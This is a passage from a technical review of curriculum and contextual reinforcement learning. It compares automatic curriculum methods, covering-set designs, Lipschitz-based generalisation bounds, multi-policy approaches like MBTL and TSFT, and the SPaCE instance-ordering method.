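| Covar-GMM | 31.2 → 38.2 | 42.0 → 39.6 | 31.5 → 39.5 | 34.3 → 41.3 | 32.1 → 32.6 |
| RIAC | 20.5 → 25.2 | 21.3 → 22.1 | 34.3 → 37.7 | 38.3 → 37.7 | 26.0 → 25.8 |
| SPDL | 6.7 → 19.1 | 17.9 → 22.9 | 10.6 → 12.9 | 18.1 → 31.0 | 9.2 → 15.4 |

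With high expert knowledge, ADR and GoalGAN each finished in the top three on three of the five challenges. Without an easy start, both lost most of that advantage, and GoalGAN beat random sampling only on the mostly trivial course, where a random start is likely to be easy.

With low expert knowledge, ADR did significantly worse than random sampling on three challenges (mostly impossible, rugged and varied agents), and GoalGAN did significantly worse on two (forgetting and varied agents). These results come from applying Romac and colleagues' statistical test to the averages and standard deviations they report, although they describe ADR as not significantly different from random sampling on any challenge. A curriculum that depends on an easy start can therefore do worse than random sampling when that start is wrong.

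On the rugged course, even a good start didn't help ADR. It stops expanding in a direction when the instances at the edge are too hard, so a patch of impossible instances can cut it off from easier ones on the other side. ADR works only if instances get steadily harder with distance from the start, so an expert would also have to know whether they do.

ALP-GMM hardly needed expert knowledge. It does not use the mastery threshold, so its low-knowledge scores in effect reflect no expert knowledge. Those scores are the best in the table on four of the five challenges. With the normal stump ranges and no expert knowledge, it mastered 52.1% of the test instances, about the same as GoalGAN with high knowledge (51.9%). Starting with easy tasks made ALP-GMM learn faster at first, but on the two challenges that Romac and colleagues examined closely, the difference was no longer significant later in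 training.

Even the methods given no expert knowledge were tuned beforehand. Romac and colleagues tried about 70 combinations of settings for each method on the normal course and kept the one that mastered the most test instances. Someone who can't run such a search on a new task might get worse results from ALP-GMM than those reported here.

### Why SPDL scored below random sampling

SPDL ended significantly below random sampling in 11 of the 15 experiments. Romac and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the normal target distribution SPDL trains for and the test instances, which were spread uniformly. They acknowledge in the appendix that a fairer comparison would need a modified SPDL, perhaps with a truncated normal target. They were working on one with SPDL's creators, but it was not ready.

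A narrow target can't explain the result. The target in PointMass was close to a single instance, but this one was centred on the middle of the instance space, with a standard deviation in each dimension of a quarter of the range. About 47% of its draws fall in the central quarter of the space, compared with 25% for uniform sampling. Training on it gives little practice in the corners but plenty in most of the space. Romac and colleagues call their targets "very large", and for that reason left out the lower bound on the standard deviation that Klink and colleagues had used.

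The starting distribution explains much more of it. SPDL had the same target in all three settings and doesn't use the mastery threshold, so its no-knowledge and low-knowledge settings are identical. High knowledge changed only the start, from a random place to an easy one. With the easy start, SPDL's average was above random sampling's on three of the five challenges, although only by about a point on two of those three. So at least nine of the 11 poor results must come from runs with a random start, and those runs all share one configuration that the benchmark counts twice.

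The target's location did matter on the mostly impossible course. Heights there range from 0 to 9, so the same rule puts the target's mean at 4.5, and about three-quarters of its draws are above 3, too high for the walker to clear. A curriculum that reached this target would spend most of its time on impossible instances. Romac and colleagues had no normal distribution that would match the test, so "high knowledge" never included a suitable target.

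SPDL still trailed the other methods when it had an easy start. On the normal course it mastered 34.0%, against 43.4% for ADR and 51.9% for GoalGAN. The mismatch between target and test may explain this gap, but so may the settings. The search selected the smallest ζ tried (0.05) and the largest step limit, so better values may lie outside the range searched. The walker also loses 100 points when it falls, which probably makes average returns negative early in training. The ζ rule would then produce a negative α unless the code prevents it.

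SPDL did worst on the forgetting challenge, where the easy start barely helped. When a reset erases the agent's skills, the curriculum should go back to easy instances. The ζ rule allows this in theory, but SPDL did not recover from the resets. Romac and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty makes it hard for the distribution to move back. GoalGAN had similar trouble, probably because it kept drawing on a store of instances that had suited the agent before the reset.

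### When nobody knows what is easy

In Stump Tracks, anyone can see that low stumps are easy. Romac and colleagues built a second environment, Parkour, where such knowledge is hard to get. Three of its six context numbers feed a fixed neural network that generates the ground and ceiling. Small changes to these numbers give similar terrain, but difficulty rises and falls unevenly across their range, so an expert would need a long search to find the easy regions. The other three context numbers set the water level and the height and spacing of objects that a climber can grab. Each run used a walker, a fish or a chimpanzee-like climber, and the curriculum did not receive this information.

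The curricula received only the mastery threshold, and ADR and SPDL had random starts. ALP-GMM, RIAC and Covar-GMM, which use no expert knowledge, mastered the most test instances on average over 48 runs per method (26.4%, 23.0% and 22.1%). GoalGAN mastered 20.3%, random sampling 16.9%, SPDL 13.5%, Setter-Solver 11.3% and ADR 6.7%. Only ALP-GMM was significantly better than random sampling throughout training.

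This ranking shows which methods work best without expert knowledge, but not how much that knowledge would help. A further test with the climber suggests that it could have helped a great deal. None of the seven curricula got the climber past 1% of its test instances. Romac and colleagues then narrowed the terrain ranges by hand and removed the water. With random sampling instead of a curriculum, and half the training time, the climber mastered more than 6%, and 30% in the best run.

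### Hand-made orders against computed ones

Li and colleagues compared a hand-made curriculum with several automatic ones on a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal D. In the simplest test, the robot had to run on flat ground at speeds from 0 to 4 metres per second, divided into eight bands. The hand-made curriculum raised the top speed as training went on.

Their own method measures learning progress, which is the change in an instance's average return since the last evaluation. It samples each instance in proportion to exp(progress/β), so a smaller β favours the fastest-improving instances more strongly. With β = 10, an instance whose return has just risen by 20 is sampled about 7.4 times as often as one whose return hasn't changed.

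With the hand-made curriculum, the robot learned the low speeds quickly. When the high speeds arrived, it kept failing at them, the failures filled the training data, and its performance at lower speeds collapsed. The learning-progress method did best overall, and it moved from slow to fast much as the expert's order did. The expert had the order right, but the fixed schedule had no mechanism for detecting that the robot wasn't ready, or for returning to easier speeds, as the learning-progress method did when progress at the top speeds stalled.

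Methods that computed difficulty from the agent didn't always produce a good curriculum either. One of the other automatic methods used the absolute size of the change in return, so it gave the robot extra practice on instances where it was getting worse as well as those where it was improving. This method neglected the easy speeds at first and later overreacted to small fluctuations in return at those speeds. Another method relied on errors in the value function's predictions, and its results varied widely between runs.

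Li and colleagues then tested six terrain types with no obvious order, and finally a space that combined terrain type, terrain difficulty, speed and turning rate. Their method performed best there too, and a policy trained on the largest space moved the real robot at 2.5 metres per second over stairs, slopes and gravel. The developers made these comparisons themselves, and a hand-made curriculum with a performance test at each stage would have been a stronger baseline than one that advances on a fixed schedule.

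*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) compared automatic and manual curricula for teaching a model to add two decimal numbers. When a single maximum length set the difficulty, the automatic curriculum beat the best manual one. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, the manual curriculum, which increased both limits together, was hard to beat, and uniform sampling was competitive. This second version seemed easier overall, which left less for any curriculum to improve.

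Experts can also contribute during training. In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment* (2022), an automatic curriculum kept an agent on low walls for the first 3 million steps. The agent mastered them but couldn't adapt to higher walls, which required a very different skill. When a person instead checked the agent's progress at regular intervals and made the task easier, made it harder or left it alone, agents solved tasks that had been out of reach. It was already known that higher walls were harder, so the person contributed by judging when to raise them.

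## How can a limited set of training instances cover the instance space?

SPDL and ALP-GMM both draw new instances from a simulator during training. A designer without such a simulator must choose a limited set, perhaps 100 instances, before training starts. If the designer doesn't know which instances will matter most, the natural choice is a covering set, spread so that every point of the instance space has a training instance nearby and the agent mostly has to interpolate.

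### Four ways to place 100 instances

Rescaling each context number to the range 0 to 1 turns the PointMass instance space into a cube whose axes are gate position, gate width and friction. A training set of 100 instances is then 100 points in that cube.

Uniform random draws are the simplest way to place the points, but they leave clusters and gaps. If the cube is divided into 100 equal cells, with four divisions for position and five each for width and friction, then after 100 random draws each cell has a 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 chance of containing no point, so about 37 cells are left empty.

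A grid puts one point at the centre of every cell. This leaves no holes larger than a cell, but it covers very few values of each parameter. The 4 × 5 × 5 grid contains only five gate widths, the narrowest being 1.25. If friction did not matter, the 100 instances would include only 20 different ones, each repeated five times.

A Latin hypercube design divides each range into 100 equal strips and places the points so that every strip on every axis contains exactly one. Shuffling the strips separately for each context number and then matching them up produces such a design. The training set now has 100 different gate widths, and the narrowest is between 0.5 and 0.575. But the design doesn't guarantee that the points cover combinations of values well. All 100 points could lie along a diagonal, so that narrow gates always came with low friction and a position on the left. Designers often generate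 many Latin hypercubes and keep one whose points are well separated.

Sobol points come from a fixed formula that places new points in the gaps between earlier ones. In two dimensions, each cell of an 8 × 8 grid contains exactly one of the first 64 points, as does each of 64 strips along either axis. A designer can extend the sequence later without moving existing points. The balance is best when the number of points is a power of two, so 64 or 128 would be a better choice than 100. It gets weaker as dimensions are added.

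### The largest distance to a training instance

To compare designs, find the context that is worst served, meaning the one farthest from any training instance. For training contexts c₁, …, cₙ in an instance space C, its distance is

$$\rho=\max_{c\in C}\;\min_{i}\;\lVert c-c_i\rVert .$$

Mathematicians call ρ the fill distance or covering radius. Here the distance between two contexts is the largest difference on any one rescaled number.

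A grid with k values per number has ρ = 1/(2k), and no other set of the same size has a smaller ρ under this distance. Each training instance covers a cube of side 2ρ. In d dimensions, n such cubes cover a volume of at most n(2ρ)^d, which must be at least 1 to fill the space, so ρ ≥ ½n^(−1/d). A grid with n = k^d points meets this limit exactly. Random draws do much worse. With 100 random points on a line, the largest gap averages about 0.05 of the range, compared with 0.01 for a grid.

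The exponent −1/d is what makes covering expensive.

| Context numbers | Cell width with 100 instances | Instances needed for cells 0.1 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 1,000,000 |

In PointMass, a cell that covers 0.22 of each range spans about 1.7 units of gate position, 1.6 of gate width and 0.9 of friction. An unseen instance can differ from its nearest training instance by half of all three amounts at once. Parkour, Romac and colleagues' environment with six context numbers, would need a million instances for cells a tenth of each range wide.

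### From distance to a guarantee

A small ρ is useful only if nearby instances give similar returns. Write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π on context c, and suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

$$|J(\pi,c)-J(\pi,c')|\le L\,\lVert c-c'\rVert .$$

This is called a Lipschitz condition. Every unseen context c has some training context cᵢ within ρ, so

$$J(\pi,c)\;\ge\;J(\pi,c_i)-L\rho .$$

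If a policy's return is 60 on every training instance, and L = 50 and ρ = 0.108, then its return on an unseen instance is at least 60 − 50 × 0.108 = 54.6.

This limits the drop from the nearest training instance, but a designer may care more about the shortfall from the best possible policy. If π is optimal on cᵢ and the condition holds for every policy, the shortfall on c is at most 2Lρ. This is because π performs at most Lρ worse on c than on cᵢ, while the best policy for c performs at most Lρ better on c than on cᵢ, where it is no better than π. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for tasks that differ only in their rewards. In that version, L limits how fast the reward for a single step changes, so without discounting the bound is also multiplied by the number of steps.

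Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017) derive L for environments whose dynamics also vary with context in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*. Suppose that moving between two contexts changes every expected reward by at most ε₂ and every distribution over next states by at most ε₁ (the sum of the absolute changes in probability). Any fixed policy's average reward per step over an episode of H steps then changes by at most ε₂ + Hε₁. If rewards change by at most L_r per unit of distance between contexts and transition probabilities by at most L_p, then L = L_r + H·L_p.

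The bound includes the factor H because small differences in dynamics add up over an episode, but this factor also makes the bound loose. With 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound would allow a change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities to shift the average reward by 1, its entire range.

### The covering argument of Modi and colleagues

Modi and colleagues build a learning algorithm on this idea. Their motivating example is medicine, where a patient's test results are the context and no single patient provides enough data to learn a good treatment policy. Pooling data from all patients provides plenty, but much of it is irrelevant to any one patient.

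The algorithm, Cover-Rmax, covers the context space with balls of radius r and treats all contexts in a ball as the same MDP. It pools their data and learns one model per ball. To make the agent explore, it assumes the highest possible reward wherever it doesn't yet have enough data. The required radius is the smaller of ε/(8H·L_p) and ε/(8L_r), where ε is the shortfall the user will accept.

The number of episodes in which the policy falls short by more than ε is provably limited. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of balls, which is about 1/r^d for balls of radius r and d context numbers. With three context numbers, halving ε halves the radius and requires eight times as many balls. The limit for each ball also grows as 1/ε³, so the total limit rises about 64-fold.

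No algorithm can avoid this dependence in the worst case. The proof places a separate hard problem at each of many well-spaced contexts, with the dynamics changing smoothly between them. Solving one problem then does not help solve the others.

Real tasks usually have more structure than that. Modi and colleagues also consider contexts that are known mixtures of a few base MDPs. Data from one context can then help with a distant one, and the limit grows only polynomially with the number of base MDPs. Passing through gates in PointMass probably has some shared structure too, since the same forces steer the mass wherever the gate is. If so, 100 instances could give much better performance than the worst-case theory suggests, but this can't be relied on without testing.

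### Where the guarantee fails

The Lipschitz argument fails when the return has a sharp threshold. For example, a PointMass policy that always heads straight down at x = 0 gets through a 2-unit-wide gate as long as the gate's centre is within 1 unit of x = 0. If the centre moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the mass hits the wall. Because the return drops abruptly at this threshold, no finite L satisfies the condition.

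Randomness in the policy's actions makes the drop gradual, but L can still be far too large for the bound to be useful. If the return fell by 50 while the gate moved by 0.01 of its range, L would be 5,000. With ρ = 0.108, the bound on the loss would be about 540, although a PointMass episode can't return more than 100.

A policy trained on an instance close to the target may still fail on the target. Klink and colleagues' hard target instance has a gate 0.5 wide at x = 2.5 and no friction. The nearest instance in the 4 × 5 × 5 grid has a gate 1.25 wide at x = 3 and friction of 0.4, so it is only 0.1 away in rescaled distance. But a policy that learned to cross at x = 3 would hit the wall on the target, because the target's opening ends at x = 2.75.

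Other thresholds come from the task itself. A robot 0.6 wide can pass through a gate 0.7 wide but not one 0.5 wide, whatever policy it follows. More training instances won't help with impassable gates, but extra instances just above the threshold could help with the narrowest passable ones. The designer would have to know the threshold to place them there in advance.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent does well on the nearest training instance. A larger set reduces ρ, but one network must then learn more instances, and the bound gives no useful guarantee near any instance the network fails on. The lemmas above compare one fixed policy on two contexts, but a network that takes the context as input in effect follows a different policy on each, and neither lemma limits how abruptly its behaviour can change between them.

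### Choices that remain with the expert

A covering set doesn't need a target distribution, but someone still has to set the bounds of the instance space. On the "mostly impossible" version of Stump Tracks, for example, nearly 80 of 100 evenly spread instances would be impossible for the walker.

Coverage also depends on the scale used to space the training values. If five gate widths are spaced evenly between 0.5 and 8, the narrowest is 1.25. Spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.7, 1.1, 2.0, 3.5 and 6.1, so two are narrower than 1.25. The CartPole tests in *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use ten values for each context number, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 10 times the default. Only one of the ten is below the default, compared with five if they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

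The designer also has to choose how to measure distance between instances. If every range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, moving a PointMass gate by 1 unit counts the same as changing friction by 0.5, since each is an eighth of its range. There is no basis in the task for treating these changes as equal, and the change in position is likely to matter much more when the gate is narrow. Modi and colleagues assume that the distance measure and the smoothness constants are already known. Ge and colleagues choose a separate distance threshold for coverage in each environment.

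Some contexts have no useful measure of distance between them. *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (2026) notes that a context can be anything from an arbitrary label or random seed to a set of physical parameters, and that choosing a suitable representation is often difficult. If seeds identify the levels of a video game, level 7 is no more similar to level 8 than to level 5,000, so spacing the training seeds evenly has no benefit.

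### Selecting instances by how the agent behaves

One way round the choice of distance is to compare what the agent does on each instance. Benjamins, Cenikj and colleagues (2024), in *Instance Selection for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this for agents that adjust an algorithm's settings while it runs. They suspected that some kinds of instance were overrepresented in the training sets and that this was hurting generalisation. Their procedure has five steps:

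1. Train an agent on the full training set.
2. Run it on every training instance and record its actions and rewards.
3. Turn each record into features, either the raw sequence or 24 summary statistics, such as its mean and how strongly successive values are related.
4. Build a graph that links every pair of instances whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and select a subset from it.
5. Train again on the subset alone.

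An existing tool called SELECTOR carries out the fourth step by choosing either a dominating set or a maximal independent set. In a dominating set, every instance left out is linked to at least one that was chosen. This is a covering set in the space of behaviour, with the similarity threshold playing the role of ρ. A maximal independent set contains no two linked instances, which removes near-duplicates, and no other instance can be added without creating a link. It is also a dominating set, because any instance with no link to the set could still be added.

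SELECTOR was tested on two problems, with ten random seeds each. In Sigmoid, the agent must follow a pair of S-shaped curves whose slope and position vary, with 300 instances for training and 300 for testing. In CMA-ES, the agent controls the step size of an evolutionary optimiser on ten mathematical functions, with four training instances and one test instance per function. On both problems, agents trained on SELECTOR's subsets did better on the test instances than agents trained on the full training set.

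This may be because the subsets were more representative, or because the agents got more practice on each instance. SELECTOR kept roughly a tenth of the instances, so a Sigmoid run of 1,000 episodes has about 33 episodes per instance on the subset, compared with about three on the full set.

Random subsets of the same size can help distinguish between the two explanations, since they give the same extra practice without careful selection. Benjamins and colleagues trained agents on five random 10% subsets, but their written discussion compares SELECTOR only with the full set and with agents specialised on single instances. For CMA-ES, a random 10% subset is also a weak baseline, because it contains only four of the 40 training instances and so misses at least six of the ten functions.

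In CMA-ES, agents trained on SELECTOR's subsets beat specialists that were each trained and tested on the same single test instance. This was surprising because the specialists should have set an upper limit on performance. The suggested explanation is that variety among the training instances helped the agents escape poor solutions in which the specialists got stuck.

On Sigmoid, instance features correlated only weakly with features of the agent's behaviour. Instances with similar contexts therefore didn't necessarily produce similar behaviour, and a training set chosen only to cover the context space may not cover the range of behaviours.

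The method's main drawback is that it trains the agent twice, for the same number of steps each time, so it uses twice as much training as the full-set agent it is compared with. Letting that agent train for twice as long would be a fairer test. Benjamins and colleagues suggest stopping the first run early, which might bring the total training down to the amount the full-set agent gets. The best settings also differed between the two problems, so a new user may need to try several.

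### Covering the space with several policies

The methods discussed so far train a single policy to handle every instance. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li et al., 2024) instead trains many policies, each on one context, and then uses whichever policy does best on each context. Its method, MBTL, chooses which context to train on next.

MBTL uses a Gaussian process to predict how well a policy trained on context x will do on x itself. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a smooth curve through the results so far and gives an uncertainty for every point on it. MBTL also predicts how much worse that policy will do on another context x′. It assumes a linear generalisation gap of θ|x − x′|, so performance falls at a constant rate θ with distance from x. This gap has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, but MBTL uses it as a forecast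 instead of a worst case.

An acquisition function combines the two into a score for each candidate context:

$$a(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\mu(x)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)-\theta|x-x'|-J_{\text{best}}(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here μ(x) is the predicted performance on x, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and J_best(x′) is the best result on x′ by any policy trained so far. The score is the expected improvement averaged over all contexts, plus a bonus, scaled by the constant β, for candidates whose performance is uncertain. MBTL trains on the context with the highest score, tests the new policy on every context, updates its predictions and repeats.

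Suppose that contexts run from 0 to 1, every policy scores 1 on its own context, θ is 1 and there is no uncertainty. A first policy trained at 0.5 averages 0.75 over the range. MBTL's score for choosing the next context is then highest at 1/6 and 5/6. Training on one of these raises the average to 0.83, and then training on the other raises it to 0.92. The three training contexts form an evenly spaced grid. MBTL departs from an even spread only when the Gaussian process predicts that some contexts will produce better policies than others.

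Cho and colleagues tested MBTL on ten traffic problems, such as controlling traffic lights at different traffic levels, and on 12 control problems, such as CartPole with varying pole lengths. They varied only one context number in each problem. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Policies trained | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBTL | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Random selection | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
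| Greedy selection | 15 | 0.747 | 0.890 |
| A separate policy for every context | 40 to 100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| One universal policy | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| Selection with all results known | 40 to 100 | 0.785 | 0.930 |

Most of the gain comes from having 15 policies to choose from. Random selection beat the universal policy by 0.15 on traffic and 0.19 on control, while MBTL beat random selection by only about 0.01. MBTL did better than random selection on 16 of the 22 problems, worse on five and the same on one. On about half the problems, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of MBTL's three runs.

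Greedy selection uses the same linear gap but assumes that every context trains equally well, so it mostly spreads its choices out. It did no better than random selection, perhaps because the scores are averages, which hide poorly covered contexts. With fifteen random training points on a line, the average distance from a context to the nearest point is 0.033 of the range, compared with 0.017 if the points are evenly spaced. If performance fell by 1 over the whole range, even spacing would raise the average score by less than 0.02. It would help much more in the contexts farthest from any training point.

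Even training a separate policy for every context gave worse results than sharing 15 policies among all of them. Training sometimes fails, and a policy from a neighbouring context can then do better than the one trained for that context. Choosing the best of 15 policies avoids many of these failures, but the universal policy was not given the same choice. It would have been useful to compare against 15 universal policies, with the best one picked for each context.

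The linear gap also fits the data only moderately well. The correlation between the predicted and actual gaps was between 0.3 and 0.5 on many problems, above 0.6 on some traffic problems, and close to 0 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. MBTL still scored at least 0.92 on every HalfCheetah problem, so its success there can't be due to accurate predictions of how performance falls with distance.

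### More context numbers and less similar tasks

*Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Cho and Wu, 2026) extends MBTL to contexts described by three numbers. Choosing training contexts becomes a clustering problem if all policies perform equally well on the contexts they were trained on, apart from differences in difficulty, and if performance falls with distance from the training context. The aim is then to minimise the average distance from each context to its nearest training context, whereas the fill distance ρ is the largest such distance. The method checks whether the results so far fit this pattern, and uses clustering if they do and the Gaussian process if they don't.

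The combined method averaged 0.29 over four problems and the original MBTL averaged 0.17, on a scale where random selection scores 0 and selection with all results known scores 1. In raw scores, the gain over random selection was again small on most problems. With a simulated two-legged walker, for example, 12 policies covered 512 contexts with a score of 0.826, compared with 0.805 for random selection and 0.568 for a universal policy.

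On CartPole, however, the universal policy did best of all the methods usable in practice, scoring 0.997 against 0.990 for the combined method. Cho and colleagues' universal policies had scored only between 0.54 and 0.72. The newer experiment also varied all three numbers at once, but it used a different learning algorithm and a narrower range (0.2 to 2 times the defaults instead of 0.1 to 10). How well one policy covers a space therefore depends a lot on the range and the training method.

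Ge and colleagues also train several policies, which they call a committee, but they maximize the probability that a randomly drawn task has a representative within a chosen distance, so some tasks may be left uncovered. Suppose a robot has to run at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 or 100, and the committee has two policies. To cover all five speeds, one policy has to be at 100 and the other at 16, which leaves four speeds up to 6 away from their nearest policy. If the designer gives up on 100, policies at 11 and 21 are within 1 of the other four.

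They tested this with a committee of three on 50 robot-arm tasks, 30 for training and 20 for testing. The tasks have no natural context numbers, so a language model converted a short description of each into 50 numbers, which were used to calculate the distances between tasks. After 250,000 training steps, the success rate was 0.48 with their grouping method, 0.33 with the best standard clustering method and 0.25 with random groups. Grouping mattered much more here than selection did for MBTL, probably because the skills needed to open a drawer and press a button differ more than those needed to balance a short pole and a long one.

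A committee of policies requires choosing which one to use on each new instance. MBTL's scores are calculated as if this choice were always right. Ge and colleagues suggest running every policy for a few episodes on the new task and keeping the best, which takes more trials as the committee grows. Running these trials is easy in a simulator but much harder with a patient or a physical robot.

### Dividing a fine-tuning budget between regions

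MBTL chooses which contexts to train on and gives each policy a full training run from scratch. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* studies how much training to give each region of the context space. Its method, TSFT, starts with one policy pretrained on a broad range of contexts, then fine-tunes several copies, each on a different small region, within a fixed total budget. A context counts as covered if at least one copy reaches a set performance threshold on it.

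TSFT first gives each copy a little training and tests it on all contexts. For every pair of copy and context, it then fits a curve of the form

$$F(y)=L\pm B\,e^{-dy},$$

where y is the amount of fine-tuning, L is the level at which performance settles (not the Lipschitz constant), B is the size of the change still to come and d sets how fast it happens. The plus or minus sign allows performance to fall as well as rise, since practice in one region can damage skills elsewhere. An integer program, a standard method for optimising whole-number choices, finds the split of the budget with the highest predicted coverage. TSFT spends part of the budget accordingly, tests the copies again, refits the curves and makes a new plan.

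The table gives the percentage of contexts covered in four domains. Vehicle routing means planning delivery routes for vehicles of varying capacity. Ant is the four-legged robot with varying gravity and friction, and Meta-World is a set of 50 robot-arm tasks. The first three columns use three copies, and Meta-World uses ten.

| Method | Vehicle routing | CartPole | Ant | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
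| Pretrained policy only | 6.8 | 66.6 | 31.1 | 58.0 |
| More training on all contexts | 9.5 | 71.9 | 31.1 | 60.0 |
| Equal split between copies | 7.9 | 72.8 | 25.7 | 70.0 |
| TSFT | 18.7 | 82.2 | 88.4 | 74.0 |
| Best split in hindsight | 26.7 | 89.2 | 100.0 | 86.0 |

The budget split mattered most on Ant, where an equal split gave lower coverage than the pretrained policy. With four copies and twice the budget, the equal split reached 64.7% coverage and TSFT reached 99.5%. In Meta-World, TSFT beat an equal split by only four percentage points. Another test fine-tuned a language model, with nine maths and coding benchmarks as the contexts. TSFT covered five of the nine, an equal split covered two, and the best of the other practical methods covered three on average.

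These results are weaker evidence about small training sets than they may seem. In Ant, the four regions together contain at most 80 of the 1,000 contexts, but the pretrained policy had already trained on the full grid. The same is true of CartPole and vehicle routing. TSFT also has to test every copy on every context repeatedly, which requires a fast simulator. It takes the regions as given, so the designer must still decide where to place them.

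## Does training order matter when the instance set already covers the space?

After a designer picks 100 training instances, the agent still has to train on them in some order. Round robin uses all of them from the start. SPaCE, the method of Eimer and colleagues, starts with one instance and adds others as training proceeds.

### How SPaCE picks instances

After each round of training t, SPaCE gives every instance i a score:

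$$d_t(i)=V_t(s_0,c_i)-V_{t-1}(s_0,c_i).$$

Here V_t(s₀, c_i) is the agent's estimate, after round t, of the return it will get from the starting state s₀ on the instance with context c_i. A large rise in this estimate suggests that the agent has just learned something useful for that instance and may soon learn more. Instances that the agent has already mastered, or that are still far too hard, should show little change.

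The algorithm has five steps:

1. Pick one instance at random as the training set.
2. Train the policy and the value function on the current set.
3. Average the absolute value estimates over the current set. If this average has changed by less than a fraction η since the last round, increase the size of the training set by κ.
4. Score every available instance, including those outside the current set.
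5. Make the highest scorers the new training set and return to step 2.

The threshold η (eta) sets how stable the estimates must be before the set grows. If it is too low, noise in the estimates can keep the set small forever. If it is very high, the set grows almost every round and training soon resembles round robin. The step size κ (kappa) is the number of places added each time. Eimer and colleagues recommend κ = 1 and a low η, such as 5%.

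Suppose a PointMass agent has four instances that differ only in gate width, and its current training set contains the two widest. The values below are invented.

| Gate width | In the current set? | Estimate before | Estimate after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 6.0 | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | yes | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | no | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | no | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

The average over the current set rises by 5%, from 5.0 to 5.25. With η = 10% and κ = 1, this counts as settled, so the set grows to three and the agent next trains on widths 2, 4 and 8. With η = 2.5%, the set stays at two, but its members change because the gate 2 units wide has overtaken the one 8 units wide.

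Scoring each instance takes one pass through the value network and no extra episodes. But the agent has not trained on the gate 2 units wide, so that gate's score depends entirely on how the network generalises from the wider ones.

The narrowest gate ranks last because the score is signed. Tzannetos and colleagues describe SPaCE as ranking instances by the magnitude of the change, as does *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024). Under that rule, the narrowest gate would rank second because its estimate fell by 0.4. With the signed score, an agent that starts to forget an instance gets no practice on it until the instance's estimate starts to rise or the set has grown enough to include it. But Li and colleagues found that a method that used the magnitude overreacted to small fluctuations.

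Scores also depend on reward scale. If returns are around 1,000 on one instance and around 10 on another, a 1% rise on the first scores higher than a 50% rise on the second. Instances in Benjamins and colleagues' CMA-ES experiments had different reward scales, which they think may have hindered learning. They suggest normalising the rewards for each instance.

An earlier version, described in *Towards Self-Paced Context Evaluation for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Eimer, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2020), ranked instances by the value estimate itself, highest first. In the example, this orders the instances from the widest gate to the narrowest. But under this rule an instance with a low maximum return always looks hard, even after the agent has mastered it.

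The 2020 version also had a stricter test for whether the estimates had settled, because it summed the absolute changes on all current instances. The later version compares averages, so a rise on one instance can cancel a fall on another, and the set can grow while both estimates are still changing.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

Eimer and colleagues prove that every instance eventually enters the training set, assuming that the agent can tell the instances apart by their contexts, that η is above 0 and κ is at least 1, and that the value estimates converge on every instance. Once the estimates on the current set have settled, their average changes by less than η and the set grows. This repeats until the set contains every instance. From then on, SPaCE cycles through all the instances, as round robin does.

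The worst case is a family of instances with nothing in common, so that practice on one never helps with another. Suppose the estimates take k steps to settle after each enlargement, and κ = 1. SPaCE then needs about |𝓘|·k steps to bring in all |𝓘| instances. With 100 instances and k = 1,000, that is a delay of 100,000 steps. If learning one instance takes K steps, round robin needs about |𝓘|·K steps in total for such a family. Since k is at most K, SPaCE takes at most about twice as long. (This assumes that the early training does not make the network harder to train later.)

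The main assumption, that value estimates converge, often fails for neural networks. SPaCE could then alternate between two groups of instances, getting worse on one as it improves on the other. Eimer and colleagues never saw this happen, but they suggest raising η until the current change counts as convergence. This forces the instance set to grow, but it overrides the test that was supposed to control the growth.

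The proof also has a gap when the estimates converge to zero. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for success and never succeeds, so its average estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. The estimates are converging, but each change is 50%, so with η = 10% the set does not grow.

Value estimates can settle while the agent is still failing. If a PointMass agent always stops at the wall, its estimates can be stable, and SPaCE will then enlarge the training set just as it would for an agent that gets through the gate. The proof therefore shows that the agent will eventually practise every training instance, but not that it will solve them. It also gives no guarantee about unseen instances and does not show that SPaCE is ever faster than round robin. By a further corollary, SPaCE reaches the optimal policy if the value estimates converge to the optimal values, but that condition assumes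 most of the conclusion.

### Results against round robin

The smallest experiment used CartPole with three pole lengths and a DQN agent, which learns to estimate the value of each action. The agent could observe the pole's length. Over five random seeds, it averaged a reward of around 150 per episode with SPaCE, compared with 25 with round robin. In one run that Eimer and colleagues examined, SPaCE used the long pole only twice in the first 40 episodes and stayed with the short or medium pole for at least three episodes at a time.

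CartPole gives one point for each time step the pole stays up, and random pushes typically earn about 20, so the round-robin agent had learned almost nothing. Mixing pole lengths doesn't usually fail this badly, as Zhou and colleagues' near-perfect universal CartPole policy shows. The large gap may therefore be due more to this DQN agent than to round robin.

The other experiments used 100 training instances and 100 separate test instances, with 10 seeds.

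| Task | What varies | Learning speed with SPaCE | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
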